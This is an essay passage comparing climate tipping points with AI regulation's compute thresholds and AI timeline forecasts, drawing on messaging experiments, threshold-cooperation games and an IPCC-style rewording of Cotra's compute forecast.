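The best experiment on the subject found a much smaller effect than either side might have expected. In *Tipping points ahead*, Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 381 people into four groups. One group read that continued emissions would cause abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds, and watched an animated temperature line curve upwards. Another read about steady change and saw a straight line. A third read only general facts about climate change, and the fourth read nothing.

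The tipping-point message changed what people believed about the climate. On a scale from 1 to 7, its readers rated the likelihood of abrupt changes at 5.57, compared with 4.81 among those who read about steady change. But overall perceived risk hardly differed between these readers, at 5.67 and 5.64, and was 5.62 in both groups without a forecast. The data were about 81 times more probable if the messages had no effect on perceived risk than if they had one.

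The tipping-point message didn't make people feel helpless either. Its readers were as likely as the other participants to think that they, or people acting together, could make a difference. The researchers also let everyone pledge part of a €50 prize they might win to an environmental group. Those who saw a forecast pledged about €7 more than those who read nothing, whether the forecast line was curved or straight.

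This is good evidence that merely mentioning a threshold has little effect on people who are already worried. But over two-thirds of the participants were women, nearly two-thirds were in their twenties, and almost all were German. The message named no ice sheet or forest, gave no date and mentioned no uncertainty. A warning that Greenland had a 43% chance of having already tipped might affect people differently. The tested message might also have a different effect in a less concerned country.

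*Public perceptions of climate tipping points* (Bellamy, 2023) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,773 people in Britain. A quarter had heard of none of the ten listed tipping points. The best known was the loss of Arctic sea ice, which 58% had heard of, although Arctic summer sea ice no longer counts as a tipping element. Half had heard of the tipping point for the Greenland ice sheet, and only a fifth had heard of the one for the AMOC.

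Fewer people expected society to respond effectively to tipping points (20%) than to climate change in general (29%). Kopp and colleagues cite this gap as a sign that the idea of tipping points discourages people. But the share expecting an ineffective response was only three points higher for tipping points (49% versus 46%), while the share answering "don't know" was five points higher. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect unfamiliarity rather than despair. Majorities also supported all six responses that Bellamy described, from 56% for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to 83% for using energy more efficiently.

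The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that hearing about tipping points caused the doubt. It does show that people with egalitarian views judged tipping points more likely and more threatening than those who favoured social hierarchy. An earlier study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia found strong fatalism about tipping points, but Formanski and colleagues did not reproduce that result. These findings don't support relying on tipping points to motivate people, or avoiding the subject for fear of causing despair.

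### Limits that people negotiate

Governments chose 1.5 °C as a goal, and nothing in the physics singles it out. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which international climate negotiators commonly confused the temperature goals with tipping points. News reports and scientific papers both use the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point". The title *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* probably added to the confusion, although the study found that the world might already have crossed five tipping points at 1.1 °C. Warming has now reached about 1.4 °C, the bottom of the threshold ranges for the AMOC and the southern boreal forest.

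The mistake can make drastic measures such as dimming sunlight seem justified to avoid a tiny amount of extra warming before the limit is reached, and can persuade people that it is too late to do anything once it is passed. A negotiated benchmark can avoid these effects and still help governments measure their progress, provided they explain that 1.6 °C of warming is still better than 1.7 °C.

AI law also uses round numbers as thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has to notify the European Commission, test the model and protect it from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply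 the same duties to models below the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same FLOP figure. The figure appeared earlier in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

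None of these laws treats its number as the point where AI becomes dangerous. The European lawmakers described training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities and expected the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. Still, the public can easily mistake the number for a danger point, as with 1.5 °C. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024 partly because rules for only the largest models could give people a false sense of security.

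Unlike a temperature goal, a compute threshold loses its original meaning over time. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2024 takes about 6 × 10²³ by the end of 2026. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to mark a fixed level of ability, but keep raising it to cover only the few most advanced models, because more and more developers can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. A law that provides only for "updating" the number doesn't specify which of these aims to follow.

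The two kinds of limit also differ in what happens when they are crossed. Passing 1.5 °C triggers no penalty under the Paris Agreement, while passing a compute threshold triggers legal duties for an identifiable company. This makes an arbitrary line much easier to defend for compute. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful even though the danger doesn't jump at that speed, because drivers and police both need to know where the rule begins.

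### Cooperation when nobody knows where the threshold is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how an uncertain threshold affects cooperation. Volunteers in groups could give up some of their money to avoid a shared disaster. If a group's total contribution fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. When the players knew the threshold, fear of the disaster usually made them cooperate. They still cooperated when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

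An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players each lose $20 if the group falls short, and each contribution costs $1. If the group needs exactly 150 contributions and has 149, the next one saves the player who makes it $20. But if the requirement is equally likely to be any number from 101 to 200, that contribution has only a 1% chance of being the one that meets it. It is worth an average of 20 cents to the player who makes it and $2 to the group, so the group would gain from it but each player does better by not making it.

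If the range contained fewer than 20 possible values, a contribution would be worth more than $1 to the person making it, and the incentive would reverse. Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in a 2014 follow-up experiment, in which groups often avoided the disaster when uncertainty about the threshold was small and almost always failed when it was large. A modest improvement in knowledge may therefore change nothing unless it narrows the range enough.

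Countries have options these players lacked, such as trade penalties and binding treaties. But the result helps explain why governments can agree on a temperature goal and then fail to meet it. Agreeing on 1.5 °C doesn't change the physical threshold, so each country still knows its own emissions are unlikely to decide whether an ice sheet tips.

The incentives are probably worse with AI, because a company that reaches a powerful capability first expects to earn a great deal, whereas no player in the game profits from crossing the threshold. The experiments also give forecasters an incentive to state a falsely precise threshold, which might produce more cooperation than an honest range. This would work only until somebody crossed the stated threshold without disaster, and forecasters would then lose credibility, as Kopp and colleagues fear.

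### How AI dates reach the public

AI forecasts usually reach the public as a year. The scenario *AI 2027* put one in its title. When it came out in April 2025, 2027 was roughly its authors' most likely single year, but their medians were later. The gap between the most likely year and the median can be large when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose the waiting time from the start of 2027 follows a log-normal curve with a median of four years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in the natural logarithm (invented figures). The most likely time is then early 2029, the median is the start of 2031, and the 90th percentile is 2038. A headline with "2029" would correctly report the most likely time, but the forecaster would give only a 21% chance of arrival by that point in early 2029.

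A percentage in a headline can mislead too. METR titled one of its forecasts *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The 99% is the share of research that AI would do, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a 99% chance of automation by 2032. The only sign that the date is uncertain is the "~".

Dropping the range from a forecast often removes its most useful part. In August 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters disagreed by decades about how long an Automated Coder might take, but each gave a chance of roughly 10% or more that it would arrive by mid-2027. A government deciding whether to prepare now needs to know about that early chance more than it needs anyone's median.

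If the median stays the same, a wider range makes an early crossing more likely, though readers may also take it as a sign that there is plenty of time. Suppose the median estimate puts a capability five orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and compute grows 10-fold a year. The chance of a crossing within three years is about 2% if the threshold's standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and 25% if it is three. The chance of a very long wait also rises, but that doesn't help anyone who is unprepared for an early crossing.

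The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. About a hundred experts write it, with advice from a panel nominated by governments. It describes where evidence is thin and where researchers disagree in ordinary words, without a fixed scale of likelihood or confidence. For example, the 2026 edition called it plausible that progress by 2030 would slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. IPCC readers would also expect to be told whether acceleration was thought to have a 5% or a 50% chance, or that the evidence was too poor to say.

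"Researchers disagree" has a similar weakness, because it could mean an even split or a few dissenters. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the AI report's writers have the final say over their text, so they could adopt a scale without negotiating each use of it. Agreeing on the probabilities would be harder, given how widely AI experts disagree.

### One AI forecast in climate form

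The core of Cotra's 2020 forecast is a probability for each amount of compute, the same form that climate scientists use for warming, though most people remember the forecast as a date, about 2050. The table reconstructs these probabilities using Cotra's weights and assuming that each anchor follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude for the genome anchor and 3.5 for the others. Each probability is the chance that a given amount of compute would be enough to train a transformative model if researchers had a few years to find a method that works.

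| Effective compute, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Chance it is enough, as of 2020 | Chance it is enough, as of 2026 | IPCC term for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 20% | 11% | Unlikely |
| 10³⁴ | 42% | 35% | About as likely as not |
| 10³⁷ | 64% | 59% | More likely than not |
| 10⁴⁰ | 78% | 75% | Likely |

The 2026 figures account for effective compute having reached roughly 10²⁹ FLOP without anyone having trained such a model. Cotra's distribution gave an 11% chance that 10²⁹ FLOP would be enough. Removing that 11% and rescaling the remaining 89% to total 100% lowers every probability, most of all at compute levels just above today's.

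The confidence grade requires a separate judgement. The evidence is weak because it consists mainly of comparisons with brains and evolution, and agreement is weak because the anchors' medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, so a fair grade would be "low". The forecast for one level of compute could then read: "An effective compute of 10³⁴ FLOP is about as likely as not to be enough for transformative AI (35%, low confidence)."

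The forecast's largest error would not have affected this version, because underestimating algorithmic progress made the date wrong but did not change the probability at each level of effective compute. Readers who want a date can apply a growth rate. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, effective compute reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in about five years.

IPCC authors would probably object to giving 35% and "low confidence" together, since they usually leave out the likelihood when confidence is low. One solution is to publish a range. Changing Cotra's weights by about half moved the 2020 figure for 10³¹ FLOP between 13% and 27%, and giving both ends would show how much the figure depends on one person's judgement. Many readers will also take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely to happen", which a short note on the direction of the probable error would help prevent. Cotra's estimate is a soft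 upper bound on the compute required, so the note could say that the true chance at each level of compute may well be higher.
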